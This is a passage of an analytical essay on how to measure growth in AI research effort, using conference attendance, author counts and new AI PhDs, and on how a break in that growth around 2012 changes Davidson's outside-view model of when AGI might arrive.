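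None of these counts covers 2010–2015, so they can't show whether research at NeurIPS and ICML sped up along with attendance. Submissions probably haven't grown at a steady exponential rate, since growth at NeurIPS was four times as high in 2025 as in 2020–2023.

### Who the new attendees were

Irpan observed in 2019 that NeurIPS was growing much faster than any PhD programme that could supply it with researchers. Undergraduate and master's programmes probably could not account for the difference either, so the newcomers had to come from industry and the wider community of data scientists. According to Irpan, attendees were increasingly likely to be enthusiasts or to work in machine learning at large companies.

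Synced noted the growing role of industry and corporate sponsorship at the 2017 conference. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple sponsor ICML and recruit researchers there, and financial firms such as Jane Street Capital and Citadel Securities are often present. Recruiters' attendance is evidence of demand for researchers, which may lead to more research in later years, but recruiters do not add to research effort themselves.

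However, Irpan's argument does not show that most of the newcomers were outside research. Companies also employ researchers, and technology firms regularly publish at these conferences. The argument is also about the growth of PhD programmes, and existing researchers from statistics, physics or engineering could have started attending without enrolling in one.

Judging by paper counts, attendance grew much faster than research. Between 2013 and 2024, NeurIPS attendance increased tenfold, while Stanford HAI's count of AI papers in computer science increased 2.5-fold. A growing share of researchers probably chose NeurIPS, and many of the other newcomers probably came to learn or recruit. Attendance could have tracked research effort only if papers per researcher had fallen by about three-quarters, which is much less likely.

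The timing also fits a surge of interest better than a surge of research. After the ImageNet result, companies could buy tickets for the next conference, but new researchers take years to train. Attendance should therefore accelerate before research effort does, and could accelerate even if research effort never did. The acceleration around 2013 is fairly strong evidence that deep learning attracted people to the field, but very weak evidence of how much faster research effort grew.

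## Numbers of AI researchers and new PhDs

Headcounts are the closest available measure of research effort, but estimates of the number of AI researchers range from a few thousand to more than 150,000, largely because the term has no agreed definition. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a workshop at which more than 150 specialists discussed how to measure AI. The participants struggled to agree on what AI is, and therefore on who practises it.

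### Who counts as an AI researcher

The narrowest counts include only people who publish at very selective conferences. The think tank MacroPolo treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers, so this group grows when the conference accepts more papers. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 2,671 in 2022, an increase of 23 percent a year. Some of the increase came from the acceptance rate, which rose from 21.6 to 25.6 percent. At the 2019 rate, NeurIPS would have accepted about 2,250 papers in 2022. MacroPolo (2019) warned that a single conference gives an incomplete picture of the field.

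MacroPolo's newer *AI Research Talent Data* page covers more than 15,000 researchers who have published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and lists 4,622 in a top tier based on NeurIPS 2024. That tier can't include every author at that conference, since the main track alone had 4,037 papers and most papers have several authors.

The Canadian company Element AI found that 22,400 people published a paper at one or more of 21 leading conferences in 2018 (VentureBeat, 2019). The company acknowledges that its count may miss work at private laboratories and think tanks and by independent researchers (TechHQ, *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*).

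Counts of everyone who publishes on AI are larger. Shirouyeh, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2024), in *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, searched Scopus for papers that mention "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "deep learning". They found nearly 54,000 authors in 2019 and 162,561 over the twenty years from 2000. The second figure includes people who published one paper early in the period and none afterwards.

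VentureBeat cites LinkedIn profile figures of 22,000 self-described AI professionals in 2018 and more than 36,000 a year later. The 2018 figure is close to Element AI's count of authors only by coincidence, since many authors are students without a job title and many AI professionals build products and do no research.

| Who is counted | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier, NeurIPS (MacroPolo) | 2024 | 4,622 |
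| Authors at 21 conferences (VentureBeat) | 2018 | 22,400 |
| Self-described professionals on LinkedIn (VentureBeat) | 2019 | over 36,000 |
| Authors of AI papers in Scopus, one year (Shirouyeh and colleagues) | 2019 | nearly 54,000 |
| Authors of AI papers in Scopus, twenty years (Shirouyeh and colleagues) | 2000–2019 | 162,561 |

Counting the staff of leading laboratories would add researchers who don't publish. But laboratories also employ lawyers, salespeople and engineers who work mainly on products, so total staff is only an upper limit on the number of researchers.

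The conference counts from 2018 are now far too low. ICML alone accepted 6,352 papers in 2026. With 4.5 authors per paper, which is close to the recent average, and 1 to 1.5 papers per author, it would have had between 19,000 and 29,000 authors. That is about as many as Element AI found at 21 conferences in 2018.

### Growth in the number of authors

Element AI (2019) reports that the number of authors at the 21 conferences rose by 36 percent between 2015 and 2018, and by 19 percent between 2017 and 2018. The three-year increase is equivalent to 10.8 percent a year, a rate at which the number would double in 6.8 years. At the 2018 rate, it would double in 4.0 years. The figures imply about 16,500 authors in 2015 and 18,800 in 2017, so growth averaged only 7 percent a year before rising to 19 percent in 2018.

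The author count grew much more slowly than other series in the same period. NeurIPS attendance grew by 31 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, and AI papers on arXiv by about 45 percent a year from 2015 to 2020. The author count is probably a better measure of research effort than either, although the conferences' limits on accepted papers may have held it down. It starts in 2015, so it can't show whether the number of authors was growing more slowly before deep learning took over.

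In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 106,622 full-length papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. They divided the papers into five subfields: artificial intelligence in general, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. The number of papers grew steadily in all five at first, and considerably faster after 2015. The number of authors also began to climb in 2015. In the much broader DeepDiveAI dataset, it had already begun to rise around 2005.

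Li and colleagues count papers and authors in the same sample, so a difference between two databases can't explain why both began growing faster. Changes at the conferences could explain part of it, however. ICLR began in 2013 and grew quickly. IJCAI, one of the two conferences in the general AI subfield, met every other year until 2015 and has met every year since 2016, which adds papers even if researchers write no more than before. The subfield's rise after 2012 also looks steeper because it follows a dip that year, which Li and colleagues attribute to conferences that did not take place.

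The study also misdates some papers. Its list of most-cited papers places *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2014, in 2017. If such errors are common, they move papers from the transition years into the period of faster growth. Li and colleagues describe the change from plots and do not estimate growth rates before and after 2015, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

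### More people, longer author lists or higher output

A paper with four authors has four authorships, one for each name. Multiplying the number of papers by the average number of authors per paper gives the total number of authorships, and so does multiplying the number of authors by the average number of papers per author. It follows that:

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

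The continuous growth rate of papers therefore equals the growth rate of authors, plus that of papers per author, minus that of authors per paper. When author lists get longer, the same number of people produce fewer papers, unless each person also signs more of them.

Shirouyeh and colleagues put the average number of authors per paper at around 2 in 2000, but it must have been at least 2.1, because 194 people wrote 91 papers.

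| | 2000 | 2019 | Increase | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 91 | about 16,000 | 176 times | 31% |
| Authors | 194 | about 54,000 | 278 times | 34% |
| Authors per paper | 2.1 | about 4 | 1.9 times | 3.4% |
| Papers per author | 1.0 | about 1.2 | 1.2 times | 0.9% |

The number of authors grew faster than the number of papers. The average author appeared on slightly more papers, but the growth in authors per paper outweighed this several times over. If papers had still averaged 2.1 authors in 2019, the same number of authorships would have amounted to about 30,000 papers instead of 16,000.

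Longer author lists may mean that each paper took more work, in which case research effort grew faster than the number of papers. Or researchers may have become more generous with credit, listing as authors people they once would only have thanked, in which case the author count overstates the growth in effort.

Longer author lists could by themselves cause a break in the growth of author numbers around 2012. Shirouyeh and colleagues report that the average author list lengthened until about 2005, stayed about the same until 2012, and then lengthened again. If author lists began to grow by 3 percent a year in 2012, and papers per author did not change, the number of authors would start growing about 3 percentage points faster, even if the number of papers kept to its old trend and each paper took the same amount of work.

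The growth rates of 31 and 34 percent are far too high for AI as a whole. The national AI conference accepted 187 papers in 1986, twice as many as this search finds for all of 2000. Most AI researchers in 2000 evidently wrote about their particular methods without using any of the three search phrases, which later researchers used constantly. The decomposition is more reliable than the totals because a change in vocabulary has less effect on the length of author lists.

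In a second example, from a set of fewer than 10,000 papers on AI, *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) counts 527 papers in 2008, 940 in 2014 and 2,085 in 2017. Growth was 10 percent a year in the first six years and 30 percent a year in the next three. Authorships rose from 1,481 to 3,287 and then to 6,973, or by 14 percent a year and then 28 percent. Papers had about 3.5 authors on average in 2014 and 3.3 in 2017, so changes in the length of author lists do not explain most of the acceleration. But authorships count a person once for each paper, so the increase could have come from newcomers or from existing authors who published more. The phrase "artificial intelligence" was also becoming popular again in those years.

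Counts from different sources can be checked against each other because the number of authors equals the number of papers times authors per paper, divided by papers per author. In the general AI subfield studied by Li and colleagues, the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024, or 3.0 percent a year. In web search and information retrieval it rose from 3.1 to 5.1, or 2.5 percent a year. Stanford HAI's count of AI papers in computer science grew by 8.8 percent a year from 2013 to 2024. If authors per paper rose by 3 percent a year and papers per author by 1 percent, the number of authors would have grown by about 11 percent a year. This is close to Element AI's 10.8 percent, although the two counts cover different groups of researchers.

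Papers on arXiv grew by 45 percent a year, while the number of authors grew by 10.8 percent and the number of authors per paper by 3 percent. These figures are consistent only if papers per author rose by 35 percent a year, or almost 2.5-fold in three years, and nothing in the other data suggests such a rise. Much of the growth on arXiv must have come from authors outside the 21 conferences, or from researchers who were already publishing and began to post their papers on arXiv.

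### Errors in telling authors apart

Counting distinct authors requires deciding which names belong to the same person. A database overcounts if it lists one person separately as "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith", and undercounts if it combines everyone called Wei Zhang into one. Mishra and colleagues list more accurate analysis of authors' names among the unsolved problems in measuring AI.

Combining people with the same name also understates growth, because shared names become more common as a field expands. Suppose a database identifies a field's *n* authors only by name, and there are *N* equally common names. The expected number of distinct names is about *N*(1 − exp(−*n*/*N*)). With 50,000 possible names, 10,000 authors would appear as 9,060 and 50,000 authors as 31,600. If the field grew fivefold in ten years, it would grow 17.5 percent a year, but the database would show 13.3 percent. Real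 names vary greatly in how common they are, which makes the problem worse. It probably also worsened as China's share of AI papers grew, since many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet.

Data cleaning can change the total even more. *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (2022) uses the same Scopus data as Shirouyeh and colleagues, but excludes authors whose gender its software could not infer from their names and other details. This leaves 115,717 authors, 29 percent fewer than the 162,561 in the other study. Excluding these authors makes growth look slower than it was if their share rises over time, but does not affect the growth rate if their share stays constant.

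Even a perfect list of names would not measure how much time researchers spent on AI. Shirouyeh and colleagues followed 9,391 authors whose first paper in the dataset appeared between 2006 and 2010. Apart from a small group of rising stars, these authors averaged 1.25 papers in their first five years, and the most common number was one. Some worked on AI full-time but used other terms in their papers, while others probably spent most of their time on another subject.

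### New PhDs in AI

New PhDs are easier to define than AI researchers because a PhD is a formal degree. The main source of data on new AI PhDs is the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association (CRA) asks North American departments about their students and staff. Stanford HAI uses the survey to count new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada by the sector that employs them.

| Year | New AI PhDs | Share going to industry |
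|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 49% |
| 2011 | 134 | 48% |
| 2012 | 154 | 66% |
| 2013 | 132 | 56% |
| 2014 | 136 | 63% |
| 2015 | 123 | 63% |
| 2016 | 201 | 67% |
| 2017 | 178 | 65% |
| 2018 | 238 | 68% |
| 2019 | 249 | 72% |
| 2020 | 219 | 70% |
| 2021 | 281 | 69% |
| 2022 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 442 | 65% |

The number of new AI PhDs fell by 4.4 percent a year from 2010 to 2015, then grew by 15.3 percent a year until 2024, doubling every 4.9 years. When two joined lines are fitted to the logarithms, the best fit has them meeting in 2014, with a decline of 3 percent a year before and growth of 13 percent a year after. The *F* statistic for this change in slope is about 19, above the large-sample threshold of 12.2 that applies when the break date is found by searching. A single jump in 2016, with the same growth rate before and after, fits hardly better than one straight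 line, so the data look more like a change in growth rate than a one-time jump.

The evidence is weaker than the test suggests, because the series has only five points before 2015 and the survey does not reach every department. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives an average response rate of 73 percent for US institutions. In its 2025 edition, the Computing Research Association switched from reporting trends as totals for all responding departments to following a fixed group of 63. The number of PhDs in the older totals could rise just because a large department answered the survey that year. The Stanford HAI figures also leave out graduates who are unemployed, self-employed or in other work, so they undercount new PhDs.

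The share of new computing PhDs who specialise in AI depends on how the specialty is defined. Inside Higher Ed reports that 28 percent specialised in AI or machine learning, according to the Taulbee Survey. That survey lists robotics and vision as a separate specialty, although deep learning had some of its first successes in vision. In a table of US doctorates from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 211 of 2,297 new PhDs in computer and information sciences, or 9 percent, have AI as their field. The gap probably arises because many people who work on machine learning describe their field simply as computer science. A low response rate does not explain it, since more than 90 percent of new PhDs respond to the government survey behind such tables.

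Stanford HAI also counts PhDs under a broader definition, a White House list of majors relevant to AI, which includes applied mathematics on the software side and industrial engineering and condensed matter physics on the hardware side. By that definition, the United States produced about 6,030 AI-software PhDs and 9,550 AI-hardware PhDs in 2024, together 35 times the Taulbee figure for the United States and Canada. Most of these graduates have skills useful for AI research, but few do AI research.

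Some of the growth in AI PhDs reflects the general expansion of computing. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, computer and information sciences rose from 2 percent of all US doctorates in 2004 to 5 percent in 2024, so the number of doctorates in the field grew about 5 percent a year faster than the total.

### The delay between entering and graduating

A surge of students entering the field between 2012 and 2015 would appear in the number of new PhDs only around 2017 to 2020, because a PhD takes about five years. Students also take different lengths of time to finish, so a sudden increase in new students becomes a gradual increase in graduates.

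For example, suppose a group of departments admits 100 AI PhD students a year until 2012 and 200 a year from 2013, and that each class graduates in equal quarters after four, five, six and seven years. The number of graduates stays at 100 a year through 2016, then rises by 25 a year to reach 200 in 2020. But enrolment starts rising in 2013, and grows 73 percent between 2012 and 2016, from 550 to 950. Since PhD students do a large part of the research in universities, enrolment is a better measure of current research effort than the number of degrees awarded.

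The number of new AI PhDs jumped by 63 percent in 2016, but most of those graduates must have started around 2010 or 2011, before the ImageNet result. The jump probably came from students who changed topic during their studies, from departments that classified their graduates differently, or from a change in which departments responded to the survey. New entrants better explain the growth from 219 PhDs in 2020 to 442 in 2024, since many of these graduates began between 2015 and 2019. If so, growth in the number of people starting AI PhDs sped up mostly after the deep learning transition.

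### People who are missing from the counts

Researchers who move to companies may disappear from counts of authors. A talk summarised by Mishra and colleagues described an exponential movement of US AI professors into industry since 2010. Among new AI PhDs, the share choosing industry rose from about half in 2010 to 77 percent in 2022, and has since fallen. Academia accounted for 66 of the 80 additional graduates between 2022 and 2024. This shift towards academia may not last. Across all computing specialties, the Computing Research Association reports that industry's share of new US PhDs with known jobs fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025.

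Companies' share of AI papers is much smaller than their share of new PhDs. In 2024 they contributed 11.5 percent of AI papers with a known affiliation, compared with 68.1 percent for academia, according to Stanford HAI. Industry papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, even as companies released a growing share of notable AI models. The latest figure may change as recent papers gather citations, but the decline suggests that companies now publish less of their best work.

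If this is right, author counts underestimate the growth in research effort. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, a fifth of them in industry, and all the academics publish but only half of the industry researchers do. Ten years later it has 25,000 researchers, two-fifths of them in industry, and all the academics still publish but only a quarter of the industry researchers do. The number of researchers has grown by 9.6 percent a year, but the number of authors has grown from 9,000 to 17,500, or 6.9 percent a year.

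Counts of new AI PhDs leave out people who switch from other fields, though author counts can include them. The number of authors at the 21 conferences Element AI surveyed rose by about 3,600 between 2017 and 2018, while US and Canadian universities produced 238 new AI PhDs in 2018. Many of the additional authors were presumably still students or had trained in other countries. Others may have been established researchers from other fields, who would add to AI research long before the number of AI PhDs rose. Tang and colleagues' count of new arXiv authors also includes such people.

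People who moved into AI are hard to separate from people who only changed how they describe their work. The 66 percent one-year rise in AI professionals on LinkedIn can't have come mainly from training, and probably included many data analysts and software engineers with new job titles. Graduate counts also depend on classification. US education statistics have had a separate code for AI and robotics programmes since 2016, but Stanford HAI notes that very few schools use it and most classify their students under general computer science. If more schools adopt the code, the recorded number of AI graduates will rise even if no more students study AI.

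New categories can also make a series erratic. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Distribution of doctoral students across science, engineering, and health fields* has figures for a category combining AI, informatics and related topics only from 2020. The category had 956 students that year, 687 the next and 1,207 in 2024. The 28 percent fall in 2021 and the growth of 21 percent a year that followed look more like a change in how students were classified than in what they studied.

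Researcher counts also don't include the growing amount of computing power each researcher uses. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 deep learning models for two computer vision tasks, published between 2012 and 2021. They estimate that a firm doing research with deep learning would rely about five times as heavily on capital, mainly computing, as US science and engineering research does. Two fields with the same number of researchers could therefore use very different amounts of resources, and the total resources going into AI have probably grown faster than its headcount.

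### Falling enrolment in computer science

US computer science is attracting fewer new students. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that new enrolment in its fixed group of departments fell by 12.9 percent for bachelor's degrees, 10.3 percent for master's degrees and 15 percent for doctorates. The decline continued in 2026. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) cites National Student Clearinghouse figures showing that student numbers fell by 18 percent in undergraduate programmes and 27 percent in graduate programmes in the two years to fall 2026.

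The fall in graduate enrolment probably exaggerates the effect on research, because most graduate students in computing are master's students. The Computing Research Association reports that the number of master's students fell by 24.9 percent in 2025 among departments that answered the Taulbee Survey in both years. In the fixed group of 63 departments, the total number of computer science PhD students rose by 5 percent that year, to a record 10,056. These departments also awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates, which the association attributes to the large classes admitted in 2020–2022.

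Between 2022 and 2025, applications to the doctoral programmes in the survey rose by 88 percent among international students and 44 percent among domestic students, so the drop in new PhD students does not mean that fewer people want to enter research. Funding, visas and the number of places may now limit entry more than interest does.

Some students may also have moved from computer science to new degrees in AI. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* reports that in 2025, 57 percent of departments that answered a question about separate AI bachelor's programmes did not have one. The survey also asks whether departments count students in such programmes in their other answers, since leaving them out would make computing appear to shrink. The smaller PhD class entering in 2025 matters most for AI research, and most of its members will not graduate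 until around 2030.

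## How growth in research effort changes a forecast of AGI

A forecaster who uses research effort to predict AGI has to pick a growth rate from this wide range of estimates. Davidson's 2021 model can be used to work out how much the choice matters, because research effort is one of its few inputs. The model's results show how a forecast responds when growth speeds up. They are not a current forecast of when AGI will arrive, because the model takes an outside view, and the results Davidson published are more than five years old.

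### Counting failed trials

The model builds on the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, *p*, and initially considered every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. If each year without AGI counts as one failure, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year after *n* failures. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI since the Dartmouth workshop, so the chance was 1/66 for 2021 and about 20 percent for the whole period through the end of 2036.

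Davidson rejects this result because the rule's starting probabilities are far too high. It would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. With one trial a month instead of one a year, the chance within ten years would have been 99 percent.

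Davidson's version has four inputs. The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that initial estimate, as if they had seen *v* successes and *v*(*N* − 1) failures before research began. The regime start is the date from which real failures count, and the trial definition fixes how much effort makes up one trial. After *n* real failures, the expected chance of success in the next trial is the share of successes among all observations, virtual and real:

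E(*p*) = *v* / (*vN* + *n*) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

If *N* is 100, fifty failures lower the estimate from 1/100 to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/105 with ten, and to 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson considers values between 0.5 and 1 most reasonable and mostly uses 1. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials then simplifies to:

*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

Before any research has begun, *n* is zero, and this chance reaches 50 percent after *N* − 1 trials. If each trial is one year and the first has a 1/300 probability of success, there is therefore an even chance that AGI takes more than 299 years.

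The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input, and it is largely a matter of judgement. Davidson looked at eleven major achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years to complete. The list leaves out failed projects, so Davidson's conservative estimate from it is 1/300. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, though proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The rarity of technologies that transformed work and society suggests a chance below 1/130. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

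With yearly trials from 1956, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 16/379, or 4.2 percent, chance of AGI by 2036. (Epoch AI's guide to the model mistakenly gives the 4 percent result as the first-trial probability.) Moving the regime start to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the human brain first became affordable, raises the chance only to 4.8 percent. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the chance to 0.2 percent if every year counts equally. Davidson also weights each year by the amount of technological progress, which was very slow in ancient times. Only 139 trials then fall before 1956, and the chance is 3.1 percent.

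### Researcher-years as trials

Counting each year as one trial gives 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson's alternative counts a trial each time the total researcher-years spent on AI rises by 1 percent. The next trial therefore takes 10 researcher-years when the field has accumulated 1,000, and 1,000 when it has accumulated 100,000.

This definition comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces technological progress:

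d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L* · *A*^*φ*

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how earlier progress affects later work. If it is positive, existing technology makes researchers more productive, and if it is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder to find.

Dividing the equation by *A* shows that technology grows at a percentage rate of *δLA*^(*φ* − 1). If *φ* were 1, this rate would equal *δL*, and doubling the number of researchers would double it. Davidson cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, among others, as evidence that this did not happen in the twentieth century. The number of researchers grew exponentially, while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. Ideas got harder to find, meaning that each further percentage improvement took more research. Jones therefore argued that *φ* must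 be less than 1.

Given that limit, integrating the equation gives *A* = *kR*^*m*, where *R* is the total number of researcher-years so far, *k* is a constant and *m* = 1/(1 − *φ*). A 1 percent rise in *R* therefore raises *A* by a fixed percentage. If *φ* is 0.5, for example, *m* is 2 and technology improves by 2.01 percent. Davidson also assumes that every 1 percent improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1 percent rise in *R* then has the same chance of producing AGI too, which is the basis for the trial definition.

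The added assumption is debatable. Davidson defends it by arguing that nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI requires, so the forecast should spread its probability over many orders of magnitude of research effort. If each researcher-year counted as a trial instead, exponential growth in the number of researchers would add trials so quickly that most of the probability would fall within about twenty years. Oddly, after a thousand years of exponentially growing effort without success, a forecaster using that definition would also be as confident as ever of success in the following year.

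With 1 percent steps, exponential growth at a yearly rate *r* produces a constant ln(1 + *r*) / ln(1.01) trials a year, or about 10.5 when the growth rate is 11 percent.

### The growth rates Davidson used

Davidson's estimates of growth in the number of AI researchers range from 3 to 21 percent a year, with conference attendance giving the highest. OECD data show AI publications growing by 9 percent a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3 percent a year over the last ten years of that period. Davidson also gets 13 percent a year by assuming that the field grew from ten researchers in 1956 to the 22,400 conference authors that Element AI counted. The 1956 figure is a guess, and a hundred researchers would give about 9 percent. Davidson prefers 11 percent, the rate from the Scopus count.

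The model also needs a growth rate for a typical research field. The fields Davidson used to estimate the first-trial probability were growing too, so their record already reflects some growth. Only faster-than-typical growth should make AGI more likely than in the yearly model. Davidson takes 4.3 percent a year as typical, which is the average growth in the effective number of researchers in US research and development from 1930 to 2014. At that rate a field completes a little over four trials a year, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year becomes about 1/1,300 per trial.

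If AI research has grown by 11 percent a year since 1956, there were about 671 failed trials by the end of 2020, and there will be another 168 by the end of 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 168 / (1,299 + 671 + 168), or 7.9 percent. Davidson's results for other growth rates, with the same first-trial probability, are:

| Growth in researcher-years per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% |
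| 7% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 11% |

When growth is 11 percent, counting researcher-years instead of calendar years roughly doubles the forecast, from 4 to 8 percent. A growth rate seven times as high multiplies the forecast by only about three and a half, because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed. If growth has been constant since 1956, the forecast can't exceed 20 percent at any growth rate, because only 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 fall after 2020.

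The forecast depends about as much on the figure for typical growth as on the figure for AI. Doubling typical growth from 4.3 to 8.6 percent, the high end of the individual fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, lowers the forecast from 7.9 to 5.1 percent. Davidson concedes that 4.3 percent may be too low, because large, slow-growing fields dominate the national total and smaller ones may grow faster.

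Davidson also defines trials by computing power, counting each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system as one trial. This definition gives a central estimate of 15 percent. The final forecast combines the three definitions, allows a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible, and again comes to about 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent.

### What a break does to the number of trials

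Davidson's calculations assume constant growth, but the definition of a trial also works when growth changes. Suppose the headcount grows at a continuous rate *g*₀ until a break and at a faster rate *g*₁ afterwards. If growth at *g*₀ has lasted long enough, the total number of researcher-years at the break is the headcount divided by *g*₀. Davidson makes the same assumption for 1956. With ten researchers that year and a continuous growth rate of 0.11, the assumption implies about 91 researcher-years of relevant work by then.

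If the headcount at the break is *L*, the field adds *L*(e^(*g*₁*τ*) − 1)/*g*₁ researcher-years in the next *τ* years. Dividing this by the earlier total, *L*/*g*₀, and adding 1 gives the factor by which the total has grown. Its logarithm is:

ln(1 + (*g*₀/*g*₁)(e^(*g*₁*τ*) − 1))

Dividing the logarithm by ln(1.01) converts it to trials. The logarithm is always less than *g*₁*τ*, the growth in the logarithm of the headcount, because the running total grows more slowly than the headcount after a break. The number of trials a year therefore rises gradually, even if headcount growth jumps at once.

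In a hypothetical case, *g*₀ is 0.11, *g*₁ is 0.20 and the break comes in 2012. These continuous rates equal yearly growth of 11.6 and 22.1 percent, so the earlier rate is close to Davidson's preferred figure and the later one is slightly above the top of the range. The field completes about 11 trials a year before the break, 15 five years after it and 19 by 2026. By then it has completed 226 trials since 2012, compared with 155 if growth had stayed at 0.11. Multiplying the new growth rate by 14 years would give 281. This overcount levels off as work from before the break becomes a small part of the total, and in this case it can never exceed 60 trials.

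A break in growth also slightly raises the share of the field's work that is recent. With the break, 89 percent of all researcher-years up to 2026 come after 2012, compared with 79 percent without it. Like the recent share of arXiv papers, the 89 percent figure doesn't prove there was a break, because steady growth of about 17 percent a year would also produce it.

### Four forecasts for 2026–2036

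The table gives the model's chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 with and without a break, and with the count of failures starting in 1956 or restarting in 2012. All four cases assume that nobody has built AGI by 2026, and use one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year, or 1/1,300 per trial. In the cases with a break, the faster growth continues until 2036.

| Growth in effort | Regime start | Failed trials by 2026 | Trials 2026–2036 | Chance of AGI |
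|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1956 | 774 | 111 | 5.1% |
| Break in 2012 | 1956 | 845 | 197 | 8.4% |
| No break | 2012 | 155 | 111 | 7.1% |
| Break in 2012 | 2012 | 226 | 197 | 11.4% |

Here the break raises the chance by about 65 percent, while starting the count in 2012 raises it by about 40 percent. Together they more than double it, from 5.1 to 11.4 percent.

However, the ranking depends on the first-trial probability. At 1/100 per year, the break raises the no-break forecast from 8 to 13 percent, while restarting the count raises it to 16 percent. At 1/1,000, the break raises the forecast from 2.1 to 3.7 percent, while restarting the count raises it only to 2.4 percent. The two have equal effects at about 1/170. A forecaster who expected AGI to be fairly easy has to lower that expectation a lot after decades of failure, and restarting the count undoes most of the reduction. Seventy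 years of failure barely change the expectation of someone who thought AGI would take a thousand years, so restarting the count has little effect on their forecast.

Restarting the count in this example removes only the earlier failures. Work done before 2012 is still included in the total used to measure each 1 percent step. If that work were irrelevant to deep learning, the total would be much smaller and the number of trials since 2012 much larger, so the forecast would change by more than the table shows.

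The break in the 2010s raises the forecast substantially only if the field keeps growing. If the headcount returned to its old growth rate of 0.11 in 2026, the field would complete about 151 trials by 2036, and the chance with a 1956 start would be 6.6 percent instead of 8.4. If the headcount stopped growing, the field would still complete 107 trials, nearly as many as without a break, because it would be so large compared with its past work. The chance would then be 4.8 percent.

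Research effort can't keep growing at such rates for very long. From 2012 to 2036, a continuous growth rate of 0.20 per year would multiply the number of researchers by about 120, compared with 14 at the old rate. Davidson calculates that if about 22,000 researchers increased by 12.9 percent a year until 2100, there would be about 360 million.

A break can raise the forecast more than rapid growth throughout the field's history would. Continuous growth of 0.20 since 1956 gives 6.9 percent for 2026–2036, less than the 8.4 percent with a break in 2012, because the field would have completed many more failed trials. Davidson similarly compares growth of 16 percent a year since 1956 with growth of 11 percent until 2020 and 16 percent afterwards. Slower past growth means fewer failures, but it also makes the total grow more slowly for some years after 2020. These effects almost cancel at a first-trial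 probability of 1/300, and both histories give about 9.7 percent by 2036. After a break in 2012, the total's growth rate has had 14 years to catch up, so the smaller number of failures matters more.

### Objections and replies

Critics often object that the model assumes a constant chance of success. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however often they tried, because they lacked the materials and the theory. Early attempts at AGI may have been equally hopeless, in which case their failure is weak evidence about attempts made now. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and suggests that a forecaster who shares this worry could choose a later regime start.

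Davidson also tests versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success much less likely. When Davidson keeps the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at 25 percent, the probability removed from the early decades moves to later ones, including the present. The forecast for 2036 with yearly trials therefore rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two required achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred.

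That reply works because the model includes no assumption about how many achievements are still missing. Davidson calculates that if three independent problems were known to remain unsolved after 64 years of work on each, the chance of solving all three by 2036 would be 0.8 percent even under Laplace's optimistic rule, compared with 20 percent for a single problem. The model excludes inside-view evidence, including evidence about whether AGI still requires several separate breakthroughs.

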